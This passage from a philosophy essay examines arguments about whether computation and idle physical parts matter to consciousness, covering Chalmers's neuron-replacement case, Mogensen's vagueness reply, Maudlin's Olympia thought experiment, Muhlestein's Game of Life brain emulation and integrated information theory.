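Joe's mistake may not be so incredible if real people are sometimes badly wrong about their experience. In Anton's syndrome, for example, brain damage leaves a person blind, but he insists that he can see. Mogensen thinks Chalmers has to explain why Joe's mistake is harder to believe than one that patients actually make.

Chalmers sets these patients aside as not fully rational, and adds that Joe has no functional pathology, since his brain works just as the original did. As Mogensen reports, Ned Block replies that Joe does have a pathology in the ordinary sense, because the process that should inform him about his experience is producing false beliefs. If we count something as a pathology only when it changes the brain's functional organisation, we have already decided that replacing neurons with working chips can't cause one. Mogensen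 agrees that Chalmers's claims about introspection need a firmer basis, but he finds Joe's situation bizarre and wouldn't be surprised if someone repaired this part of the argument.

Anton's syndrome also differs from Joe's case in that we can find out the patients are wrong by asking them to describe what is in front of them, whereas Joe would pass every such test. The syndrome therefore doesn't show that anyone could make a mistake that, like Joe's, affects nothing they say or do. But the tests that show ordinary people to be accurate couldn't detect such a mistake, so our never having found one isn't much evidence that it can't happen.

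A commenter on Schwitzgebel's post gives a less familiar example. Under hypnosis, people with a hand in painfully cold water may say that it is painful but doesn't hurt, or that it isn't painful at all. They might be denying a pain they feel, attending to something else, or somehow blocking the signals from the hand. A racing heart would be some reason to suspect they are in pain. No such sign could count against Joe's report, because his body reacts just as it would if the report were true.

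Healthy people can also be wrong about their own experience. Most of us overestimate how much colour and detail we see away from the centre of our vision. If you look straight ahead while a friend slowly brings a playing card in from the side, you will probably see it moving well before you can tell its suit. People can also fail to notice large changes. In one kind of experiment, someone is talking to a stranger when another person takes the stranger's place during a brief interruption, and the participant sometimes continues the conversation without noticing.

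These examples help Chalmers's critics only a little. Someone who fails to notice the new stranger may not have been comparing faces, and could have spotted the change if told to look for one. Joe will never discover that the uniforms look pink to him, however long he stares at them. In another 2025 post, Schwitzgebel says that introspection is less reliable about whether we constantly experience things we aren't attending to, but that it can reliably detect an intense headache or a bright red shape near the centre of our vision. Joe's headache and the uniforms he is watching are similarly easy cases. So ordinary mistakes don't show that Joe could be wrong about them, and the stronger reason to expect him to be wrong is that the surgery would hide the change from him.

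Gaps in consciousness might be easier to miss. Chalmers worries that surgeons could make experience blink on and off. In response, Mogensen suggests that consciousness may normally come in separate frames, with gaps between them. This hypothesis is unproven, but if it is true, we shouldn't expect to notice the gaps, because we aren't conscious during them.

### No definite experience to be wrong about

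Mogensen can accept that conscious people judge their experience accurately even during the surgery, because on his view Joe is never both definitely conscious and wrong about his experience. He combines neural holism, the view that brain areas contribute to experience only as parts of a brain-wide pattern, with the assumption that consciousness has vague boundaries.

The vagueness comes from the word "brain", because nothing settles exactly how many neurons a brain needs. One way to deal with a vague word is to consider every reasonable way of making it precise. As a simple illustration, suppose there are five of these, which require at least 30, 40, 50, 60 or 70 per cent of the original neurons:

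| Neurons left | Definitions on which this is still a brain | Does the person have the original experience? |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5 of 5 | Yes |
| 65% | 4 of 5 | No definite answer, but close to yes |
| 45% | 2 of 5 | No definite answer |
| 20% | None | No |

A statement is true if it holds on all five definitions and false if it holds on none. If it holds on only some, it is neither, but it can be closer to one than to the other. So "this person has the original experience" becomes gradually less true as the neurons disappear. No particular neuron is definitely the one whose loss ends the experience, since the definitions put the end at different neurons. Joe sees either bright red or nothing, rather than pale pink, and there is no fact about which of the two it is.

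However, each definition puts the end of experience at some step, so "Experience ends at a single step" is true, although it is not true of any particular step that experience ends there. Other philosophers think that vague words have exact boundaries that we can never discover, in which case replacing one particular neuron would end experience. Mogensen therefore also argues that a sudden loss of experience would not be absurd.

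Mogensen imagines writing "Teru is wearing brightly colored yellow socks" again and again, pressing more lightly each time. The writing gets fainter until the sentence is gone, but the socks it describes stay bright yellow throughout. In the same way, whatever carries Joe's experience could weaken while the experience still represented bright red uniforms. When we examine an experience, we mostly notice what it represents. If we attend to our experience of the sky, for example, we find ourselves attending to the blue of the sky. Joe would therefore be unlikely to notice that something was wrong. Mogensen's answer makes sudden disappearance, one of Chalmers's two options, easier to accept. A vivid experience could end at one small step because that step removes the last of what was carrying it.

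Mogensen thinks this is better than a recent defence of sudden disappearance by Miguel Ángel Sebastián and Manolo Martínez. They suppose that the vividness of experience, *H*, changes over time according to the equation dH/dt = LH + H³ − H⁵, where *L* represents the number of active neurons on some scale. Vividness settles where the right-hand side is zero. It can settle at a positive value as long as *L* is at least −0.25, and when *L* is exactly −0.25 that value is about 0.71. If *L* falls any further, vividness can settle only at zero, so losing one more neuron could end the experience. Mogensen objects that they give no reason to think vividness follows such an equation. Under the equation, vividness would also pass through every value between 0.71 and zero on the way down, so the experience would still fade, perhaps quickly.

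Mogensen's own answer implies that Joe is wrong to believe that he is definitely conscious, a problem Mogensen discusses only in the published paper. He replies that the claim about accurate judgement is a generalisation from people we have observed, and that nobody has observed an agreed case of indeterminate consciousness. In the abstract of his March 2024 working paper, he also said that we should become less confident that systems made very differently from us can be conscious. He leaves this out of the published abstract and claims only that the argument can be resisted.

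Many philosophers, including Chalmers, think there can't be borderline cases of consciousness. Mogensen can't believe that evolution, which moved from single cells to human beings by small steps, crossed a sharp line between unconscious and conscious life. He also points out that people who identify consciousness with brain activity have no reason to accept that consciousness has a sharp boundary, since what counts as brain activity is vague.

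Holism is more of a problem, and in the 2024 version Mogensen called his reliance on it the greatest weakness of his answer. Without it, replacing the visual areas first would leave Joe definitely wrong about whether he sees. But Chalmers himself accepts a form of holism, with some reservations. One reason to reject holism is the neuroscientist Victor Lamme's suggestion that local activity at the back of the brain may be enough for visual experience. Such activity might never reach the areas that produce reports, so healthy people could have experiences they can't make any judgement about. Anyone who rejects holism for this reason should also doubt Chalmers's claim about accurate judgement. Mogensen allows that there may be other reasons to reject holism.

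Computationalists could adapt his answer to fixed-sequence components. If an experience is a single computation across the whole brain, then as the new parts go in, the brain passes through the same states, but it becomes less clear that it is *computing* them. Halfway through, there might be no definite answer to whether the person still had the original experience, and so no definite mistake. A computationalist could then deny that experience survives to the end of the series. But people who think that neurons matter can say the same about silicon, so a computationalist who answers the reversed argument this way can no longer use Joe's mistake against them.

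## Whether parts that are never used can affect experience

Bishop also argues that his robots keep their experience because a path a program never takes can't affect what the robot feels. This argument doesn't depend on what anyone would notice. Computationalists can't accept it as a general rule, because they need the transitions that never happen to explain why a rock isn't running the brain's program. They therefore have to allow that two systems could go through the same physical activity for an hour and have different experiences, just because they would have responded differently to something that didn't happen.

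Thirteen years before Bishop's papers, Maudlin (1989), in *Computation and Consciousness*, argued that this is unacceptable. He set out three claims and tried to show that they can't all be true:

- **Sufficiency:** anything that runs the right program on the right input has a certain experience, such as a toothache, while it does so.
- **Necessity:** nothing has this experience unless it is carrying out a nontrivial computation.
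- **Supervenience:** two systems engaged in exactly the same physical activity over a period have the same experiences, if any, during it.

Sufficiency and necessity express computationalism. Supervenience is the principle that Bishop borrowed in 2009. Maudlin supports supervenience by pointing out that a toothache happens at a definite time and that all of it is there while it hurts, so it should depend on what is going on in the brain at that time. Putting an inert object next to someone with a toothache should not change the pain if the object has no physical effect on the person.

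Maudlin asks how little a machine can do while still running the program. He doesn't object to odd materials, and finds it no harder to understand how water in pipes could produce a toothache than how neurons do.

### Klara and Olympia

Maudlin imagines Klara, a Turing machine running a program that computationalists say produces experience. Klara could be built from anything, but Maudlin makes it clockwork, with a row of water troughs as its tape, each either full or empty. Computationalists say that Klara has a toothache when it runs on one particular tape.

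Maudlin then builds a second machine, Olympia, in four steps:

1. He rearranges the troughs in the order in which Klara visits them during this run. If Klara returns to a trough, he puts another trough at the later place and connects the two with a pipe, so that both are full or both are empty.
2. He adds an arm that travels once along the row, filling some troughs from a hose and emptying others by knocking out their plugs. The arm makes all the changes that Klara would have made, but it does the same thing whatever the troughs contain.
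3. He puts a float in each trough, fixed at the level the water should have when the arm arrives. The arm releases the float as it passes. If the water is at the expected level, the float stays still.
4. Beside each trough he puts a complete copy of Klara, in the state that Klara would have reached at that point, with a wooden block jamming its gears. A chain connects the block to the float. If the float moved, the chain would pull out the block, this copy would take over, and another chain would stop the arm.

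One more copy, at the end of the row, takes over after the arm has finished. On the original tape, the arm travels along the troughs while the floats stay still and the copies do nothing. On any other tape, the arm works as it should until it reaches the first trough with unexpected contents, and then a copy of Klara continues correctly. Olympia would therefore process every possible tape as Klara would.

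We can do the same for the car's mileage counter, which could not run the program of Turing's wheel because it had no brake. Suppose the counter runs for three seconds, with three spare wheels beside it, one in each position. If someone pulls the lever, the counter stops and the wheel in the right position takes over. There are eight ways in which the lever could be on or off over the three seconds:

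| When someone first pulls the lever | Number of ways | What goes through the right states from then on |
|---|---|---|
| First second | 4 | The spare wheel at q1 |
| Second second | 2 | The spare wheel at q2 |
| Third second | 1 | The spare wheel at q3 |
| Never | 1 | The counter alone |

If nobody touches the lever, the spare wheels never move. But the counter runs the wheel's program only if they are there.

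Maudlin's problem for computationalists is that the necessity, sufficiency and supervenience claims conflict. The arm alone responds to nothing, so by the necessity claim it has no toothache. With the copies attached, it runs the program, so by the sufficiency claim there is a toothache. But the same physical activity occurs in both cases on the original tape, so by the supervenience claim the two cases can't differ in experience.

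### Pins, blocks and rust

A computationalist might say that the activity isn't the same, because what an event is depends partly on what would have happened under other conditions. Maudlin answers with a pinball machine. If we launch the ball in exactly the same way each time, it follows the same path. If we remove pins that the ball never touches, it still follows that path, and for the same reasons. Removing them might change where a ball launched differently would go, but it changes nothing about the actual ball's journey.

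He then makes the difference between the two Olympias much smaller by leaving the copies in place and hanging a thin piece of metal between the gear teeth of each one, where it touches nothing. If a chain pulled out the wooden block, the gears would jam against the metal. Olympia can no longer process other tapes correctly, so the computationalist has to say that the toothache has gone. Alternatively, the chains might rust a little more on each run, until they would snap if pulled. The toothache would then end on a run that differed from the one before only by a little rust. If the chains weakened one at a time, Olympia would go through a series much like Bishop's, losing one unused ability after another.

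Maudlin also applies the point to a brain. Suppose researchers record the firing of every neuron twice, and between the recordings someone cuts a synapse that plays no part in the activity. The firing is exactly the same both times. Most people would infer that the experience was the same too, but Maudlin says a computationalist must allow that it may have changed or disappeared.

That slightly overstates the computationalist's difficulty, since losing one synapse hardly changes what a brain would do, and the change in experience could be correspondingly slight. Cutting every connection that stayed silent during the recording would be a much better test, because the computationalist would then have to say that something important might have changed.

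Maudlin thinks the case weakens the original replacement argument too. Pylyshyn found it astonishing that replacing cells with chips could make someone's words meaningless. But chips are physically very different from neurons, whereas the metal between the gears doesn't touch anything. If the metal can end a toothache, it's hard to insist that replacing neurons with silicon couldn't. This reply works well against Pylyshyn's appeal to astonishment, but less well against Chalmers, whose argument also relies on the claim that a rational person judges his own experience correctly.

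Some computationalists might stop trying to explain consciousness and explain only intelligence, which seems more like a disposition than a toothache does. Maudlin doesn't think this would help them much. We could build an Olympia whose arm writes out the solution to a problem. The same movements would count as intelligent with the pieces of metal removed and stupid with them in place. This seems less absurd to me than the vanishing toothache would to most people, because we do judge intelligence partly by what someone could have done with a different problem.

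### Filming a computer

According to *Olympia's Beautiful and Profound Mind*, a mailing-list post about Maudlin's argument, the logician Bruno Marchal found a similar argument independently in 1988. In his filmed-graph argument, also called the movie-graph argument, the computer is a network whose elements signal to one another with light. Someone films a run that supposedly comes with an experience, then projects the film back onto the network. If an element breaks, light from the film still reaches its neighbours at the right moment. More and more elements could fail until the film supplied all the signals and nothing was computing.

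Marchal kept computationalism and rejected the assumption that experience depends on physical activity. He thinks computations exist as numbers do, without a machine, and that the physical world arises from them. Mallah doubts that this helps, because if computations exist in this way, so do sequences of states that merely look like computations, and Marchal still needs counterfactuals to tell the two apart.

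Marchal's projector inspired a version with a simpler computer. In *Counterfactuals, Computation, and Consciousness*, Muhlestein (2013) imagines Woody, an emulation of a human brain that runs on an enormous grid of identical cells. Each cell has a light, detectors for the lights of its eight neighbours, and a circuit that follows the rules of John Conway's Game of Life. The cell turns on if exactly three neighbours are on, stays as it is if exactly two are, and otherwise turns off. A large enough grid can run any program. When Woody receives signals for the smell of a rose, he says that he is conscious and smells a lovely rose.

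A row of three lit cells illustrates the effect of a projector on such a grid. At the next step the row becomes a column of three, and then a row again. If an end cell had been off at the start, the other two would have gone dark at the next step. But if we record the three cells and project the recording onto them, the neighbours of an end cell receive its light from the projector even when it is off, so the row still turns into a column. The grid no longer responds to whether the end cell is on. If all three cells are on, as they were in the recording, every cell detects what it would have detected without the projector and follows the rule as usual.

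Muhlestein projects a recording of Woody's whole run onto the grid while the run repeats. If Woody's experience requires full counterfactual sensitivity, it should disappear when the projector comes on. Muhlestein then adds a device that would turn the projector off if any different input arrived. The system as a whole would again respond correctly to other inputs, so the experience should return, although the device does nothing during the run. The experimenters could also replace the device with a promise to switch off the projector before they change the input, and then whether Woody smells the rose would depend on whether they can keep that promise.

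Chrisley objected that by Bishop's standards a calculator couldn't really add. Muhlestein considers the same objection about multiplying 6 by 7, and answers that nobody doubts the grid produces the right result. The dispute is about whether experience comes with it, so we can't assume that experience works like multiplication. This is fair, but a computationalist can still say that experience does work like multiplication.

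Muhlestein concludes that we should reject computationalism. He expects a computationalist to look for a physical difference between the two runs, so he keeps the total light the same in both. Normally each cell gives out four times the light a detector needs. During the projection, the cell and the projector each give out twice what the detector needs.

But the projector's recording now supplies half of the light that reaches a detector, and that half would have been enough without the cell. The computationalist has less to object to in the clamp that Gidon and colleagues described, because it injects no current. Still, one can say that the projector, like the clamp, is an outside influence and not part of the computer. On that view, the experimenters' promises don't matter either, because they aren't part of Woody.

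### What an idle part contributes

A disposition normally has a physical basis that is there all the time. This is a reply to the objection that facts about what would have happened are too insubstantial to affect experience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a glass vase, which is fragile because of its irregular atomic structure, even while it sits on a shelf. Similarly, Olympia's ability to deal with other tapes consists in its floats, chains and copies of Klara, so when the chains rust, the physical basis of that ability changes.

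Maudlin accepts this. He says that what a system would do depends on its whole physical state, and he denies only that a difference in what it would do is always a difference in its activity. So we have to separate two principles:

| Principle | What has to be the same | Can idle parts affect experience? |
|---|---|---|
| Physicalism | Everything physical about the two systems | Yes |
| Maudlin's supervenience claim | Only their physical activity over the period | No |

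A computationalist who says that idle parts matter is rejecting Maudlin's claim, which a physicalist can do. Bishop is therefore wrong that letting unused states matter is a form of dualism, and Muhlestein is wrong that it would need a non-physical explanation.

In *Counterfactual computational vehicles of consciousness*, Chrisley defends computationalism in this way, arguing that systems with different dispositions always differ in some of their actual properties too. He concludes that if computationalism is true, neuroscientists who look for the basis of an experience only in what the brain is doing at that moment won't find all of it.

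Chrisley connects this with the theory that seeing something involves expecting how it would look if you moved. When you look at a tomato, you expect to see more red skin if you walk round it. He treats this expectation as a disposition to enter the state you would be in if you had that view. If he is right, ordinary experience depends on what would happen if you moved, even when you don't. But the expectation might also involve brain activity of its own, so the example doesn't show that a completely inactive part can affect experience.

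Mallah adds that idle parts still obey the laws of physics. The forces on a motionless gear cancel out, and the gear would accelerate if they didn't. It therefore has "if-then" properties, which computation depends on. This is true, but stones have such properties too. The point explains how idle parts can affect what a system would do in other circumstances, which Maudlin never denied, but not why they should affect what the system experiences.

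Mallah in effect admits this, since he thinks we have to weigh two intuitions against each other. It seems incredible that elaborate machinery could matter to consciousness without ever moving. But it also seems plausible that if-then relationships and feedback loops matter to consciousness, and these can depend on machinery that isn't moving.

Chalmers replied to Bishop that it is hard to see how *any* physical property affects experience, which somewhat weakens Maudlin's question too. But activity is less puzzling than dispositions, because we have evidence that it matters. When surgeons stimulate a brain, the patient reports an experience. We have no such evidence about idle parts, but we could hardly expect any. If we disabled only parts that were idle during an experiment, the person would still say the same thing.

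### Whether Olympia computes

Computationalists could instead deny that Olympia is running the program, as Barnes (1991) does in *The Causal History of Computational Activity*. He says that a machine computes something from an input only if the input is an active cause of what the machine does. The water in Klara's troughs helps to determine Klara's next move, whereas Olympia's arm moves on by itself. If Olympia isn't computing, its lack of a toothache doesn't count against computationalism.

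But the water may do something. When the arm releases a float in a full trough, the water holds the float up. If the float fell, the arm would stop. So the water is one reason the arm keeps moving, just as a shelf is one reason a vase doesn't break. Barnes has to say that holding something in place isn't enough to be an active cause. But the brake on Turing's wheel also works by holding something in place, and we want to count the brake as an input.

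The rules that stop rocks from counting as computers may give the computationalist a better reason to exclude Olympia. While the arm is moving, its position stands for Klara's internal state. If the arm has reached the fifth trough, the first four must have held the values specified on the original tape. The arm's position therefore gives information about earlier values that Klara's formal state might not give, which Mallah's rule about information forbids. Mallah doesn't use the rule against Olympia. He thinks it is stricter than necessary, so it can't show decisively that Olympia isn't computing.

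Colin Klein also sides with the computationalist. In *Dispositional implementation solves the superfluous structure problem* (2008), he describes the difficulty as a mismatch between consciousness, which depends on activity, and computation, which seems to depend on structure that may never be active. He proposes a different account of implementation, in which computational activity depends only on changes in the intrinsic properties of the material that runs the program. On this account, a system can also run a program on some inputs without being able to run it on all of them.

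If so, attaching copies of Klara to the arm, or jamming them, can't affect whether the arm is computing. A severed synapse that played no part in the activity isn't a problem for Klein either. But he must say which inputs a system has to be able to handle. If handling the actual input were enough, a part that followed a list might qualify as computing. To exclude it, he has to rely on the dispositions of the active parts. Klara's gears move as they do because of how they respond to the water, whereas a part that follows a list doesn't respond to its inputs at all.

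Hardcastle (1993), in *Conscious Computations*, also defends computationalism. She thinks Maudlin fails to distinguish an algorithm for computing a function from the actual computations, and that a computational theory of consciousness remains possible once we do. Like Klein and Barnes, she disputes Maudlin's idea of what computing involves and doesn't challenge the claim that idle machinery can't affect experience.

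### A monitor, a fuse and Bob

Mallah considers what a computationalist should say about a machine that has the right activity but would go wrong on other inputs. In one of his examples, which is much like the idle clamp, a monitor would correct a computer if it departed from a list of expected states, but the computer never departs from it.

Mallah responds by leaving the monitor out of the computation and treating what it does as an input, which is "no correction" at every step. If that input stayed the same, the computer would respond correctly to everything else. It therefore has the same dispositions as any other computer of its kind, so on a computationalist view it should have the same experience. Computationalists can say the same about the idle clamp and about Woody's projector, whose light is an input that happens to leave every cell as it would have been without it.

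The same method gives a different result for Olympia. Without the monitor, we still have a working computer, so the monitor would interfere with an ability that the computer has by itself. But without the copies of Klara, we have only an arm that waters some troughs, so the copies provide an ability that the arm lacks.

A second example is a computer with a fuse that blows whenever a green square appears, stopping the computer. As long as the square is red, the computer goes through all its usual steps and responds as usual. Mallah treats "stopped" as one more value that a part of the computer can have, provided it's independent of the others. He thinks this computation is a good candidate for being closely related to the original, perhaps closely enough to come with the same experience.

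If Bishop deletes only a robot's unused instructions, the robot is like a computer with a fuse, so the computationalist has a reason to agree that it still experiences red.

In Mallah's third example, nothing computes. Suppose five switches are set to 10001, which is 17 in binary, and a sixth has been at 1, meaning "prime", since it was made. Someone claims that the sixth switch shows the result of testing whether the number is prime. The switch is right for 17, and it would also be right for other numbers if a man called Bob came by, worked out the answer and set it, but he isn't going to come.

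Like the computer with the fuse, the switches give the right answer for the actual input but can't be relied on for others. Mallah says this computation is trivial, since any bit anywhere could be the output, so it can't have the same experience as a real test for primes. This must be right, but Mallah has no general test for when two computations are closely related. The obvious difference is that in the computer with the fuse, the input actually causes the steps that lead to the output, while the switches' factory setting has nothing to do with the number 17.

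If Bob stood beside the switches and would certainly step in for any number other than 17, he and the switches would make a small Olympia. The output would then be right for every number, but an input of 17 still wouldn't cause the output.

### Comparing the cases

The table compares each altered system with the original over a single run. Causal links are the effects that the parts actually have on one another.

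| Case | Same activity? | Same actual causal links? | Same counterfactual sensitivity? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functional replacement | Same signals, different material | Yes | Yes |
| Deleted branches | Yes, apart from any tests that go with them | Yes, if the remaining steps still respond to their inputs | No |
| Playback that overrides the neurons | Same firing | No | No |
| Partial brain | Only in what remains | Only within what remains | Only within what remains |
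| Idle monitor | Yes | Yes | Yes for the computer, no for the computer with its monitor |
| Olympia, compared with Klara | No, only the same changes to the tape | No | Yes |

Olympia has Klara's sensitivity to other inputs without the causes and effects that normally go with it, whereas the computer with its monitor has all the usual causes and effects but would not respond correctly to other inputs. If sensitivity alone is enough for experience, Olympia has the toothache. If actual causes are enough, the monitored computer has its usual experiences, even if we count the monitor as part of it.

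Most people will find the monitored computer the better candidate for having experience. This suggests that we may be bothered by how little goes on in Olympia's active parts, rather than by its idle machinery as such.

### Whether actual causes are enough

One could therefore say that experience depends on the right pattern of actual causes and effects, and drop the requirement that the system would have responded correctly to every other input. Maudlin is sympathetic to something like this. His argument leaves open that a silicon brain, or one made of water pipes, might be conscious, because signals still pass between its parts. In Olympia, however, nothing passes along the slack chains. They carry information only in the sense that they would have moved if the tape had been different. He allows that running a program may be *necessary* for consciousness, as long as the activity itself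 supports the right dispositions without needing a stationary copy to do so.

This proposal gives attractive answers. It implies that experience survives functional replacement, the presence of an idle monitor and the loss of a silent synapse, but not playback that overrides the neurons. It also implies that Bob's switches and Olympia's arm never had experience.

But causation is hard to separate from counterfactuals. On one familiar account, developed by the philosopher David Lewis, an event causes another if the second wouldn't have happened without the first. In the brain with the idle clamp, a neuron fires because of signals from its neighbours, but if they had stayed silent, the clamp would have made it fire anyway. In its simplest form, the account therefore implies that the neighbours didn't cause the neuron to fire, which is clearly wrong. Philosophers have proposed many ways to handle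 such backups but haven't agreed on one. A natural suggestion is that the neuron responded to its neighbours through its own normal disposition to do so. This would bring dispositions back into the theory, but only those of active parts.

Parts can also have effects by doing nothing. A dark cell in Woody's grid turns on only if exactly three of its neighbours are lit, so the other five have to be dark. Muhlestein suggests cutting the power to every cell that never lights up during the run, which leaves all the lights the same. If the dark cells count as causes, it may matter that they are now dark for lack of power and not because of the rule. If they don't count, the causal pattern leaves out much of what determines how each cell behaves. In brains too, one neuron often fires because another has stopped inhibiting it.

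The proposal also makes it harder to exclude rocks. Chalmers's argument that an arbitrary object is very unlikely to implement a complex automaton relied on the requirement that every possible state have the right successor. A run of a hundred steps includes only a hundred of those transitions, so it's much easier to find a mapping that fits them afterwards. *Consciousness, counterfactual robustness and absurdity*, a forum post, accepts that anyone who looks only at actual causal chains and ignores almost all the physical detail should allow for "tortured walls", whose particles happen to affect one another in the pattern found in a brain in agony. We could avoid this by requiring biological neurons, but that would mean giving up computationalism. We could instead make a long list of acceptable materials, but according to the post, we could probably never know what to put on it.

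The best option for a computationalist may be a middle position, on which each part must respond to its actual inputs because of how it is disposed to respond to inputs of that kind, but the whole system doesn't have to cope with everything that might have happened. Klein's account seems to allow this. For a wall to have an experience, its particles would then need dispositions like those of neurons, and it would not be enough for them to affect one another in the right order on one occasion. The computationalist still has to say how wide a range of inputs each part must handle. There may be no exact answer, in which case whether a system has an experience could sometimes be a matter of degree.

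### Silent neurons in integrated information theory

Like computationalists, supporters of integrated information theory (IIT) think idle parts matter to experience. IIT rejects computationalism, but it also gives a role to neurons that aren't firing.

In IIT, an experience depends on how the present state of a system's parts limits what its past and future states could be. For example, suppose a unit fires only when both of its inputs are on. If the unit is silent, the inputs can't both have been on a moment ago, so its silence rules out one of their four possible states. If someone has disabled the unit, it will be silent whatever its inputs were, so its silence rules out nothing. The actual calculation is much more complicated, but this is why IIT treats a silent neuron differently from a disabled one.

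Tononi and Koch accept that a cortex whose neurons were nearly all silent, but ready to respond, could support an experience, but not if those same neurons were disabled, even though the amount of firing would be the same. So IIT also implies that cutting the silent synapse in Maudlin's example could change a person's experience.

According to IIT, idle parts can matter to experience only if they belong to an integrated whole whose parts affect one another in both directions. Olympia's copies of Klara, which would each be started by a single chain, probably don't meet this condition. A supporter of IIT can therefore deny that Olympia has a toothache without accepting Maudlin's principle. But anyone who rejects computationalism because they think only activity can matter to experience has to reject IIT for the same reason.
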